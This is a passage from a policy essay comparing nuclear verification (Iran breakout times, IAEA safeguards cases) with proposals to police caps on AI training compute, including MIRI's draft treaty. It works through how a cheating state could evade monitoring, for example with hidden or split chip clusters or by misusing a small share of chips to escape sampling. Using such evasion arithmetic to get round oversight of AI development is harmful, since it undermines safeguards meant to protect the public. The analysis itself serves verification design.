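The computing power that other states own would not protect them from cheating on an AI treaty in the way those 2,000 surviving warheads would under an arms treaty. Declared warheads go on deterring whether or not the other side cheats, but under a cap on training, declared chips do only permitted work. Suppose a state hides 50,000 H100e (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic) while its rivals own 5 million. The hidden chips equal 1% of the rivals' stock, a smaller fraction than 200 warheads against 6,000, but they would be the only chips in the world working on the forbidden model.

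The declared chips provide a margin only if their owners can quickly switch them to the same task. Suppose the forbidden model takes 10²⁸ FLOP, hundreds of times as much as the largest runs of 2024. The hidden chips would need more than six years at full speed, while the rivals' 5 million chips would need about 23 days. If the rivals discovered the project after two years, they could decide to overtake it and finish within about a month, four years ahead of the cheater.

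This reserve is less reassuring than submarines at sea. Using it means rushing to build the kind of model the treaty was supposed to prevent. It is also what Iklé called restoration, because it removes the cheater's lead but leaves the cheater no worse off than if there had been no treaty. The reserve disappears if the treaty requires states to dismantle their chips, and better software could also cancel it. If only the cheater had a hundredfold gain in efficiency, its 50,000 chips would be as good as 5 million. A gain that large takes nearly seven years if the compute needed halves every year, but it might come sooner if the cheater's AI systems were speeding up its research.

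The margin also shrinks if a small lead is enough. If the first state to finish an AI system could use it to disable its rivals' computers or weapons within days, a hidden project that finished a week early would matter more than all the declared data centres. A treaty that bans such a system is like one that cuts both nuclear arsenals to zero, where a single hidden bomb is militarily significant. Daley writes that some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint.

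Others think the nuclear approach does not fit AI at all. Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy in 2026, call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and governments can cap. They see AI as a general-purpose technology and say countries are competing over its industrial inputs. They argue that China, which is behind in models and chips, would gain from slowing everyone else down. Their objection is strongest against limits on AI as a whole. A cap on very large training runs is narrower, and the inputs they mention include chips, which inspectors can count. But it would still be hard to say how many hidden chips are too many.

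### Warning instead of a cap

To get around this, Daley proposes a less demanding agreement, under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Both could still build whatever they liked, but neither could do a large run in secret. A joint technical body would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request access if something looked wrong. The parties would agree beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Daley says this is weaker than a cap on capabilities, but makes surprise less damaging without asking either side to stop building.

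A warning agreement should also be easier to enforce than a cap, because cheating on it gains less. A country that cheats on a cap advances while its rivals stand still, but under a warning agreement the rivals are advancing too, so an undeclared run wins at most a temporary lead. Suppose cheating is worth 100 under the cap and 20 under the warning agreement, with a penalty of 50 in both cases. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating is then 67% for the cap and 29% for the warning agreement. But if the only penalty for breaking the warning agreement is that the other side stops declaring its own runs, and the cheater loses just 10 from this, the required chance rises to 67% again.

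A warning agreement would not stop either country from openly building something dangerous. It would also appeal only to governments that do not expect a lead to last. Daley says a country that thought it was about to win a permanent advantage would have no reason to announce its progress, although the country behind it would welcome the announcement. So an agreement is easiest to reach when a secret run would do the least harm.

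Daley's central claim is that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same data could show how fast a state can mobilize its computing and which sites do national security work. Even a series of reports stating only that a laboratory has complied might reveal how often it runs experiments. The inspected state also has to consider what its rival could learn from stored data using the AI systems available in five years. It therefore hands over less, leaving more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the treaty then use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which revive the fear of spying.

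In 1963 the same conflict between assurance and secrecy left the two sides deadlocked over whether to allow three inspections or seven. Daley wants to ease it with monitoring channels that report only whether the inspected side is complying, keep little data, and let that side check what was collected. He concedes that nobody has shown this to work against a hostile government, and that such channels would not restrain ordinary espionage.

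### What the negotiators expect

American officials who have raised AI limits with China describe suspicion that arose well before any discussion of monitoring. Seth Center, who led the US delegation to talks in Geneva in 2024, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese side was courteous but sought geopolitical advantage. Jake Sullivan, who was US national security adviser at the time, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Beijing sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Both accounts come from the American side. Center also thinks that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously, and that having several capable models of its own has made Beijing more confident.

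Gladstone AI, which wrote a US government-commissioned assessment of catastrophic AI risk in 2024, interviewed leading arms control negotiators and published the results in 2026 as *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. Its founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, discussed the findings with the podcast host Liron Shapira, and Jeremie called a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. The history of the test ban partly supports him, since the Senate rejected a comprehensive ban in 1999, 36 years after the dispute over three inspections or seven. But the Senate approved both the INF Treaty and START, so ratifying an agreement with a rival is difficult but possible.

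The brothers do expect some kind of deal, after a disaster. Jeremie Harris described a scenario in which an AI system cuts off power to 93 million people for a month and kills two million, and the American and Chinese presidents then negotiate directly. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, has made a milder version of the point, saying that concrete joint steps "might also need some accident or crisis" (Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*). So far the two governments have agreed to talk. Axios reported that after their summit in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. These are closer to Daley's exchange of warnings than to a cap.

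An emergency deal would still have to be verified, and Harris said the technology to confirm that China had stopped does not exist today. Presidents who reach an agreement within weeks of a catastrophe will have to use whatever monitoring methods are ready. Seismologists from several countries spent two decades developing and testing the methods used in the comprehensive test ban's monitoring system, and Daley argues that AI cannot wait that long. He wants government agencies, laboratories and chip makers to start testing candidate systems now, before either side has a treaty position to defend.

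## Iran and other nuclear cases: breakout time and what followed detection

Presidents negotiating an AI agreement after a disaster would have to decide how much warning they needed if the other side cheated. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal faced the same question and chose about a year. Under the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted closer inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union.

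The year was a breakout time, which here means how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium (about 90% uranium-235) for one bomb. Breakout time measures what a country could do, not what it intends. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020) points out that every country has a breakout time.

### How to calculate it

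Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges. These spin uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward, leaving the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235. One machine achieves little, so engineers link many of them in cascades, where each stage passes its richer gas to the next. They measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). To a first approximation:

breakout time = SWU still needed for one bomb ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU each performs in a year)

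*Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (Heinonen 2015), a Washington Institute fact sheet, estimates that one weapon requires about 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium, in line with the IAEA's significant quantity. Producing that much from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. Iran was running about 9,000 IR-1s, its oldest centrifuge model, each of which produced between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. At 1 SWU each, they would have needed 5,000/9,000 of a year, or between six and seven months. The 2015 nuclear deal left 5,060 running, which gives a breakout time of just under 12 months at the same rate.

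Better centrifuges shorten breakout time, just as more centrifuges do. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* estimates that the newer IR-2m produces 3–5 SWU a year. Iran had installed 1,000 of them, and running these alongside the 5,060 IR-1s would have cut breakout time from a year to between six and seven and a half months. The deal put the IR-2ms in storage under IAEA monitoring.

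The starting material matters even more. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and enrichment removes them. At 3.67%, the level the deal allowed, about 26 are left. At 20% there are four, and at 60% there is less than one. Most of the work therefore comes at the beginning. The physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser call low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work", a phrase quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015).

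Suppose Iran keeps the same 5,060 IR-1s, each performing 1 SWU a year, and changes only what it feeds into them:

| Starting material | Work left for one bomb | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 5,000 SWU | 12 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (about 3.5%) | about 1,200 SWU | 2.9 months |
| 20% enriched | about 500 SWU | 5 weeks |
| 60% enriched | about 60 SWU | 4 days |

The times for natural and low-enriched uranium come from Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*. The 20% calculation uses the Arms Control Association's figure that enriching to that level takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. The 60% row uses an estimate by Princeton physicist Rob Goldston that raising Iran's whole stock of 60% uranium to 90% would take 564 SWU. The IAEA thinks the stock could yield up to ten bombs, which works out to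 about 60 SWU per bomb.

The shortest times leave out practical delays. Operators would have to reconfigure the cascades, some machines would break, and bomb-makers would lose material in manufacture. The table also assumes that Iran has a full bomb's worth of each material. But the pattern holds after these corrections. A partly trained AI model stores work as partly enriched uranium does, so a state that had openly trained one up to a treaty's limit would only have to do the rest of the training in secret.

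### Why a year

Before the deal, the US government put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. According to the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, though not all were running, and about 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium. One bomb takes roughly 1,000 kg of low-enriched uranium, so Iran had enough material to enrich for about ten bombs.

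The negotiators limited each term of the breakout calculation. For ten years, Iran could operate no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of them IR-1s. For fifteen years, it could not enrich uranium above 3.67% or keep more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride gas. Uranium makes up about two-thirds of the gas by weight, so 300 kg contains only about 7 kg of uranium-235, compared with the 25 kg in a significant quantity. Iran would have to get the rest by enriching natural uranium.

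If 300 kg counts as three-tenths of a bomb's worth of feed, the total effort falls from 5,000 SWU to about 3,900. The permitted machines would need about nine months to do that work at 1 SWU each per year, or twelve at 0.75. The promised one-year breakout time therefore depended on how well the IR-1s worked and how much time Iran lost reconfiguring them. More detailed models tend to give longer times than this arithmetic. The Foreign Policy Research Institute cites one by the Institute for Science and International Security, in which 6,000 IR-1s with 500 kg of low-enriched uranium would take a year.

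Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the Obama administration's National Security Council, later wrote that the one-year breakout time was meant "to generate an international response to any Iranian move to build weapons". The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes him and a State Department official, who called breakout time a useful way to quantify negotiating goals and said that it helped in "selling" the deal. The text of the deal does not require a one-year breakout time, as the Congressional Research Service noted in 2023, but US officials expected its limits to produce one.

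With inspectors monitoring the enrichment plant continuously, detection would use up little of the one-year breakout time. Center on Global Energy Policy's *Iran Nuclear Agreement One Year Later*, Senate testimony, estimated that governments would have nearly the whole year to respond, by force if necessary. Even if inspectors had needed two weeks to confirm a dash for a bomb, governments would still have had more than eleven months to act. The IAEA's ordinary safeguards leave far less time in the case of separated plutonium, which a state can convert for use in a bomb in weeks. The negotiators gained most of their warning by lengthening the breakout time, and only part of it through faster detection.

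The negotiators also settled part of the response in advance. If Iran broke its commitments, American and European sanctions would snap back into place, and the UN Security Council's earlier sanctions could return too. The U.S. *Senate Hearing 113-677*, from December 2014, records the objection that nobody could rebuild the sanctions regime quickly, so even with a year's warning, the only option left would probably be military.

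Breakout time leaves out the work of turning the uranium into a weapon. In 2015 US intelligence thought this work would take Iran about a year, but Iran could do it while the centrifuges were running, so the total was still about a year. The Arms Control Association adds that a government would be unlikely to risk sanctions or an attack for a single untested bomb. Building several would take more material and more time, which would give others longer to react.

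### Sneak-out

All these estimates assume that Iran would use the plants that inspectors were already watching. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) thought this unlikely, because Iran knew inspectors would almost certainly catch it quickly. It thought a secret parallel programme, or "sneak-out", might be more attractive to Iran, which had tried this repeatedly. The Congressional Research Service confirms that the one-year figure, the best-known number in the deal, covered only declared facilities, although the US government had long judged that Iran was more likely to use covert ones.

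To guard against sneak-out, the negotiators tried to make a secret plant hard to supply. The IAEA was to monitor Iran's uranium mines and mills for 25 years and its production of key centrifuge parts for 20. Iran would have to divert uranium and centrifuges for a secret plant from the monitored supply chain or smuggle them in. If inspectors suspected an undeclared site, they could ask to enter on 24 hours' notice, and any dispute over access had to end within 24 days.

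Critics worried that Iran would use the 24 days to clean up. Moniz (2015), a nuclear physicist who was then US energy secretary, responded in *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Affairs Committee* by citing an earlier case. In February 2003, the IAEA asked to visit a suspicious site in Tehran. Iran delayed the visit for six months and made a substantial effort to remove the evidence, but swabs from the building still revealed nuclear activity. This is good evidence that inspectors can detect enrichment after the fact, but it provides little evidence about whether they would detect it in time.

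The 24-day dispute period is short compared with a year, but not for a country with a stock of 60% uranium. Goldston estimates that one cascade of 175 IR-6 centrifuges, a more advanced model, performs about 912 SWU a year. At 60 SWU per bomb, it could turn 60% uranium into a bomb's worth of weapons-grade material in about 24 days, so Iran could have finished just as the inspectors gained access. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* adds that a stock of 60% uranium allows secret sites to be smaller and easier to hide. The limit on enrichment levels therefore did more to guard against sneak-out than the one-year figure suggested.

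### From twelve months to less than a week

In May 2018, President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal, and it reimposed sanctions. A year later, Iran began to exceed the limits, and the estimates shrank:

- In late February 2020, Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* gave 3.8 months.
- In June 2020, estimates ranged from three to six months.
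- In March 2022, after Iran had begun enriching to 60%, a State Department official gave as little as one week.
- In May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency gave "probably less than one week".

Iran did this openly. It told the IAEA its plans in advance, inspectors reported each step, and Iranian officials said they would return to the limits if the other parties delivered the promised sanctions relief. Detection was as early as it could be, yet for six years nobody managed to reverse the breaches. One possible reason, based on the earlier formula, is that deterrence weakens as the penalty shrinks. By 2019, Iran was already under the American sanctions meant to punish a violation. With much of the penalty already imposed, even perfect detection could add little deterrence.

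Some of the lost breakout time also could not be recovered. Iran could ship out uranium and dismantle centrifuges, but its engineers would still know how to run advanced centrifuges and enrich to 60%. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* warned that this knowledge could make a one-year breakout time impossible to restore, and State Department officials agreed that a return to the deal would yield a breakout time of less than a year.

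In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, but not in response to a detected attempt to build a bomb. A public US intelligence assessment that year stated that Iran was not building one. A very short breakout time makes it tempting to strike before a violation, because a government that waits for proof has only days to decide and act. In 2020, the Arms Control Association had warned that preoccupation with breakout could be used to justify an attack, which would delay the programme but might also push Iran towards a bomb.

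The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating and ended most inspections. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* on 19 November 2026 that Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the strikes. In the latest quarter, the IAEA had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency has lost track of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. Its guidelines call for checking such material every month, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026), so by that November it had missed about 17 checks in a row.

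Another gap is at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant there in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. They never went, and the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material.

Access became even harder after a second American and Israeli campaign began in February 2026 and killed Iran's Supreme Leader. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections under threat of attack. On 15 November, its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would stay out until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. He also suspected that the IAEA wanted access to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, says there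 is no technical obstacle to a visit.

Iran has shown some signs of restraint. Grossi told the Security Council in October that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair the damaged facilities, and in March the US director of national intelligence testified that Iran had not resumed enrichment. Iran's foreign minister has said that the uranium is under rubble and that there is no plan to dig it out. But nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time with confidence. The size of the uranium stock was known to a tenth of a kilogram in 2025, but its condition, its location and the number of working centrifuges are now uncertain.

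In *IAEA Inspections and Safeguards*, Henry Sokolski doubts that restoring the old access would be enough. He heads the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, which has long criticised the IAEA's timeliness goals, and he argues that timely detection is impossible in any country with an enrichment plant. Breakout times support this claim for a country holding uranium enriched to 60%, but less so for the programme the 2015 deal allowed, where breakout at the declared plant would have taken most of a year. Even there, he could fairly reply that a hidden plant was the greater worry.

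### Who noticed, and who acted

Iran is one of six states that the IAEA has found in non-compliance with safeguards. The others are Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004) and Syria (2011). In *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, Patrick Roberts (2012) examined the four most prominent cases and found "scant evidence" that the IAEA had ever prevented a diversion in time.

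| State | Who exposed it | IAEA finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | The United States, shortly before the 1991 Gulf War | 1991 | Defeat in a war over Kuwait opened the sites to inspectors |
| North Korea | IAEA inspectors, with US satellite images | 1993 | A freeze on plutonium production in 1994, withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, a nuclear test in 2006 |
| Libya | Its own government, though foreign intelligence may already have known | 2004 | Libya gave up the programme |
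| Iran | An opposition group | 2006 | The 2015 deal, then the strikes of 2025 |

In all four cases, the IAEA appeared to have met its timeliness goals, because those goals covered declared material and most of the illicit work lay outside it. Iraq enriched uranium and experimented with reprocessing in buildings at its Tuwaitha nuclear centre that its inspection agreements did not cover. Libya had traded in illicit nuclear material since the 1990s, and the IAEA did not notice the violation for years.

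North Korea is the only one of the four cases in which inspectors discovered the violation, and the only one in which the country went on to build a bomb. The inspectors had more legal authority there than usual, and they caught the violation 13 years before the first nuclear test. The important delay came after detection, when diplomacy froze the plutonium programme for some years but did not end it. Iklé's 1961 question about what happens after detection is more useful for explaining this case than inspection schedules are.

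Iran's case is more mixed. Patrick Roberts notes that intelligence agencies gave the IAEA documents in secret, which let Iran dismiss them as political and delayed any penalty. The 2006 finding took nine years to lead to a deal. Yet Iran had no bomb by then, and US intelligence believes that Iran stopped its weapons programme in late 2003, a year in which inspectors were pressing to see the Tehran site. Exposure may have contributed to that halt, as may the American invasion of Iraq in March of that year.

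Patrick Roberts concludes that better sensors and larger budgets will not be enough, because inspectors need a government's permission to enter and the international system has no standard penalty for refusing entry or leaving the treaty. He wants governments to agree on penalties before they know which state will incur them, since penalties improvised afterwards will look partisan.

### The cases that never happened

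Defenders of inspection can reply that this record, like the four cases Koch and colleagues studied, contains only failures, because a deterred violation leaves no trace. If 12 governments wanted a bomb and fear of detection stopped half of them, six would cheat. Six would also cheat if only six wanted a bomb and inspections stopped nobody. The number of violations therefore doesn't show how many violations inspections prevented, and most of the 181 countries that had safeguards agreements in 2012 may never have wanted a weapon.

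South Korea comes closest to a visible success. In 2004, as it brought the Additional Protocol into force, it disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium as recently as 2000, and that other unreported experiments went back to 1979. The government said the scientists had acted without telling senior officials. The IAEA's board expressed "serious concern" but did not refer the matter to the Security Council. Patrick Roberts thinks the prospect of wider inspections made South Korea report the experiments and possibly abandon work it would otherwise have continued. But the earliest experiments had gone undetected for more than two decades.

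How states cheated is better evidence about safeguards than how many did. Herman Nackaerts, then head of safeguards at the IAEA, observed in 2011 that the serious cases had involved undeclared or previously exempted material in countries with few declared facilities. He meant this as a criticism of the system, but it also suggests that states were reluctant to use inspected material and facilities. Building a hidden enrichment plant is slow and expensive, and a government free to choose would rather use the uranium and machines it already has.

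If so, inspections at declared sites pushed determined states towards hidden ones. How much this helps depends on how much slower and more conspicuous the hidden route is. For uranium under the 2015 limits, that route meant obtaining thousands of centrifuges and a secret supply of ore. An AI treaty would push cheaters towards undeclared computing, and how much they would need depends on the treaty's limits.

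## Limits on training compute: what inspectors would have to catch

In 2023, researchers began to work out how inspectors could police such limits. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors could retrieve the snapshots and compare them with the owner's account of the run. They would also track chips from the factory onwards, so nobody could collect a large stock in secret. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, written at about the same time, Mauricio Baker used what states had accepted for nuclear weapons to judge whether they would accept such a system.

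Baker took over the nuclear standard almost unchanged, citing the IAEA's 90% detection goal and its inspection intervals. He adds that weak verification gives states another reason to cheat, the fear that others will cheat first. He reads the nuclear record favourably, since no state is known to have tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. But finding undeclared activity, which an AI treaty would need at least as much, has been slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether such activity existed in 60 of the 132 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and the Additional Protocol in force.

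*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors must confirm that states use their declared computing as they claim, and that nobody has undeclared computing on a large scale, which the paper takes to mean thousands of AI chips running for several months. That would give inspectors months to notice, but the actual time depends on where a treaty sets its limits. AI has no agreed counterpart to the IAEA's table of quantities and deadlines, and the nearest thing to one is a draft treaty.

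### A treaty with numbers in it

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote the draft at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They think that AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task could plausibly cause human extinction, and they want to stop anyone from building it until it can be done safely, which may take decades. The draft sorts training runs by size:

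| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval in advance, with inspectors monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The last rule exists because developers have already published many large models, and nobody can take them back. A treaty can still keep people from improving them much. It could allow exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medicine.

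These limits are tight. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use training compute as a proxy. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

To enforce the limits, the draft requires states to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. States would have 120 days to find and register these chips and would update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The draft also restricts research into better training methods and faster chips. An Executive Council, at first made up of just the United States and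 China, would run the system and have a technical body under it.

The draft leaves far less room for failure than the nuclear system does. Four states have acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of them after leaving it, and the treaty has survived. But an AI breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while members of the treaty. If seven states cheated on an AI treaty and each faced a 90% chance of timely detection, the chance of catching all seven in time would be 0.9⁷, or 48%. Raising that to 95% would require about a 99.3% chance of timely detection for each state.

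Scher and colleagues would answer that far fewer states should want to try to cheat. They call the incentives illusory because, in their view, everybody loses a race to superintelligence. A government that agrees with them sees no gain from cheating (G in the earlier formula) to weigh against a penalty. But they accept that the treaty must also deter governments that disagree.

### How long a forbidden run takes

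The IAEA derives its deadlines from conversion times. The equivalent for a cap on training is the time a set of chips needs to perform the prohibited number of operations. H100s rarely run at their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips. At a more realistic 4×10¹⁴ operations per second each, 1,000 of them would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁴ operations.

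The draft itself gives a shorter estimate of just under 12 days for 1,000 H100s to reach the limit. It assumes that developers use less precise 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and that the chips run at half their peak speed.

If a training run takes 29 days, monthly inspections are too slow to catch one that starts just after a visit. Inspectors must also leave time for the response. Under the draft, a state that comes under suspicion has five days to explain itself, and once the Council has approved an inspection, the state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Suppose the Council takes two days to decide, the inspectors take two days to confirm the violation, and shutting the site down takes four. The response would then take 14 days, leaving 15 for detection, so inspectors would have to check at least every two weeks. If the run takes 12 days,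 as the draft estimates, it would finish before the response did, even if inspectors noticed it on the first day.

Raising the limit would not make a forbidden run take longer if the cheater had proportionally more chips. Reaching a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP with 100,000 H100s would take 29 days, the same as reaching 10²⁴ FLOP with 1,000. The larger run would be much easier to detect, though, because the chips alone would draw 70 megawatts at 700 watts each.

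The same 100,000 chips could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about seven hours, and the draft lets large data centres keep running existing models. Periodic visits would be too slow to catch a violation there, so the draft requires continuous on-site monitoring. This could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to check the results. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off.

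A cheater's goal, however, would be to train a dangerous model, not merely to pass 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues put the limit well below the level at which they expect danger, much as the Iran deal capped enrichment far below weapons grade. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP. Training it would take 79 years on a thousand hidden H100s, eight years on 10,000, and about nine and a half months on 100,000. Monthly checks would be ample in the first two cases and adequate in the third. If a dangerous model takes only 10²⁵ FLOP, 10,000 chips could train it in 29 days. The length of the response window thus depends on how much compute a dangerous model requires, which the draft concedes nobody knows.

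### Random checks in declared data centres

Inspectors could not examine every chip in a data centre of 100,000 every day, but they could check a random sample, as the IAEA does with cans of plutonium. If the operator uses 10% of the chips for forbidden work, each check has a 90% chance of missing them. The chance that 44 checks all miss is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%, so inspectors have a 99% chance of finding at least one misused chip. If the operator misuses only 1% of the chips, 44 checks have a 36% chance of finding one, and inspectors would need 459 checks for a 99% chance.

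A cheater would therefore like to misuse as few chips as possible, but the fewer it uses, the longer the run takes. Suppose inspectors make 44 random checks every day in a data centre of 100,000 H100s, and each chip works at the realistic speed used above:

| Share of chips misused | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of detection on the first day | Day on which detection reaches 99% | Days left to respond |
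|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 days | 99% | 1 | 2 |
| 1% | 29 days | 36% | 11 | 18 |
| 0.1% | 289 days | 4% | 105 | 184 |

The cautious cheater is harder to detect but leaves others far more time to respond. The reckless one is detected on the first day but still finishes unless somebody at the site can stop the run within two days. At a large declared data centre, the difficult part is therefore responding in time. More checks would hardly help, but an agreed right for resident inspectors to cut the power on the spot would.

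The calculation also assumes that a check always exposes a misused chip. If operators could disguise the work half the time, inspectors would need about twice as many checks. If 1% of checks on properly used chips looked suspicious, 44 checks a day would produce about 160 false alarms a year at this one site, and inspectors would have to resolve each one before accusing anyone. Snapshots like Shavit's would let an inspector see what a chip had been doing last week as well as today, but they would not help an inspector who arrived after the run had finished.

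*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also from MIRI, describes a method closer to the IAEA's material accounting. A data centre records what its chips have done, inspectors verify as much of the record as they can, and the operator has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days on chips that each perform 4×10¹⁴ operations a second. A data centre with 100,000 chips supplies nine million chip-days in 90 days. If inspectors cannot account for 1% of them, the missing 90,000 are enough for three forbidden runs. To rule out one run, the accounts would have to be accurate to about a third of a percent. Inspectors have the same problem with plutonium at reprocessing plants.

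The MIRI researchers also suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links internally and very slow links to everything else. This setup could still answer users' questions, but the slow links would be too slow for the constant exchange of updates that a large training run needs. Inspectors would then mainly have to check cables, which is easier than interpreting software. Like chips designed to block forbidden work, this is partly meant to prevent violations.

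Baker and colleagues want to combine several verification methods, and they describe six layers: security features built into the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They consider the layers largely independent, so each could catch what the others miss. If the layers were fully independent and each had a 30% chance of detecting a violation in time, together they would have an 88% chance, close to the IAEA's standard.

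Until engineers have done much more development and testing, a determined state could probably get around the three layers that rely on hardware. The other three need much less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each of these three independently had a 30% chance of detecting a violation, together they would have a 66% chance. That is slightly too low to deter a state that stands to gain twice as much from cheating as it would lose by getting caught.

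### Finding chips that nobody declared

A state that expects close monitoring in its declared data centres may prefer to train elsewhere. The MIRI researchers would look for secret training by tracking chips rather than relying on spotting hidden buildings, since several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might train a model together, and each would be hard to find. Chips are easier to follow through the supply chain. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of an essential machine.

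For chips that have already left the factory, size is what matters. The draft gives deadlines for bringing clusters of different sizes under monitoring and rough judgements of how hard they would be to find:

| Cluster (H100e) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at a realistic speed | The draft's estimate | How hard to find | Deadline for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
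| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 day | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 9½ months | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Difficult | Year 2 |

Satellites can spot the largest sites in the table, and the smallest clusters are nearly invisible but take years to reach the limit. The difficult case is a site with about 1,000 chips, which reaches the limit within a month but draws only about 0.7 megawatts. The draft compares this to the power used by 1,000 American homes, and many ordinary factories use more.

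A cheater could also split its chips among sites that each stay below the limit. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100s, just over 1,000 chips in total, would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, which is little for a government. If they could train together without losing efficiency, the run would take 29 days. The draft forbids states from splitting up clusters for this purpose and bans research into training methods that would make it practical. It also counts chips networked to work together as a single cluster, wherever they are. Inspectors would still have to detect violations of these rules.

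Inspectors would compare declared chips with manufacturers' sales records, look into sites with unusual power use, and interview technicians. They might visit every aluminium smelter, since a smelter's electricity supply would suit a secret data centre. Sales records will have gaps, because smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The draft treaty therefore relies heavily on whistleblowers. It would offer them and their families asylum and void any contract that forbids them to speak. International safeguards on nuclear material have no such protection.

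### A significant quantity that keeps shrinking

In this scheme, 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to the significant quantity, and the time a cluster needs to perform them corresponds to the conversion time. A state either has eight kilograms of plutonium or it doesn't, but any number of chips will eventually reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A single H100 would take about 79 years at the realistic speed. An inspector therefore cannot say that a hidden stock of chips is harmless without also saying for how long.

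Both numbers shrink as training methods improve. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold every year, which is faster than the halving assumed earlier for illustration. Suppose that 10²⁴ FLOP is the right limit on the day the treaty begins, and that progress continues at this rate:

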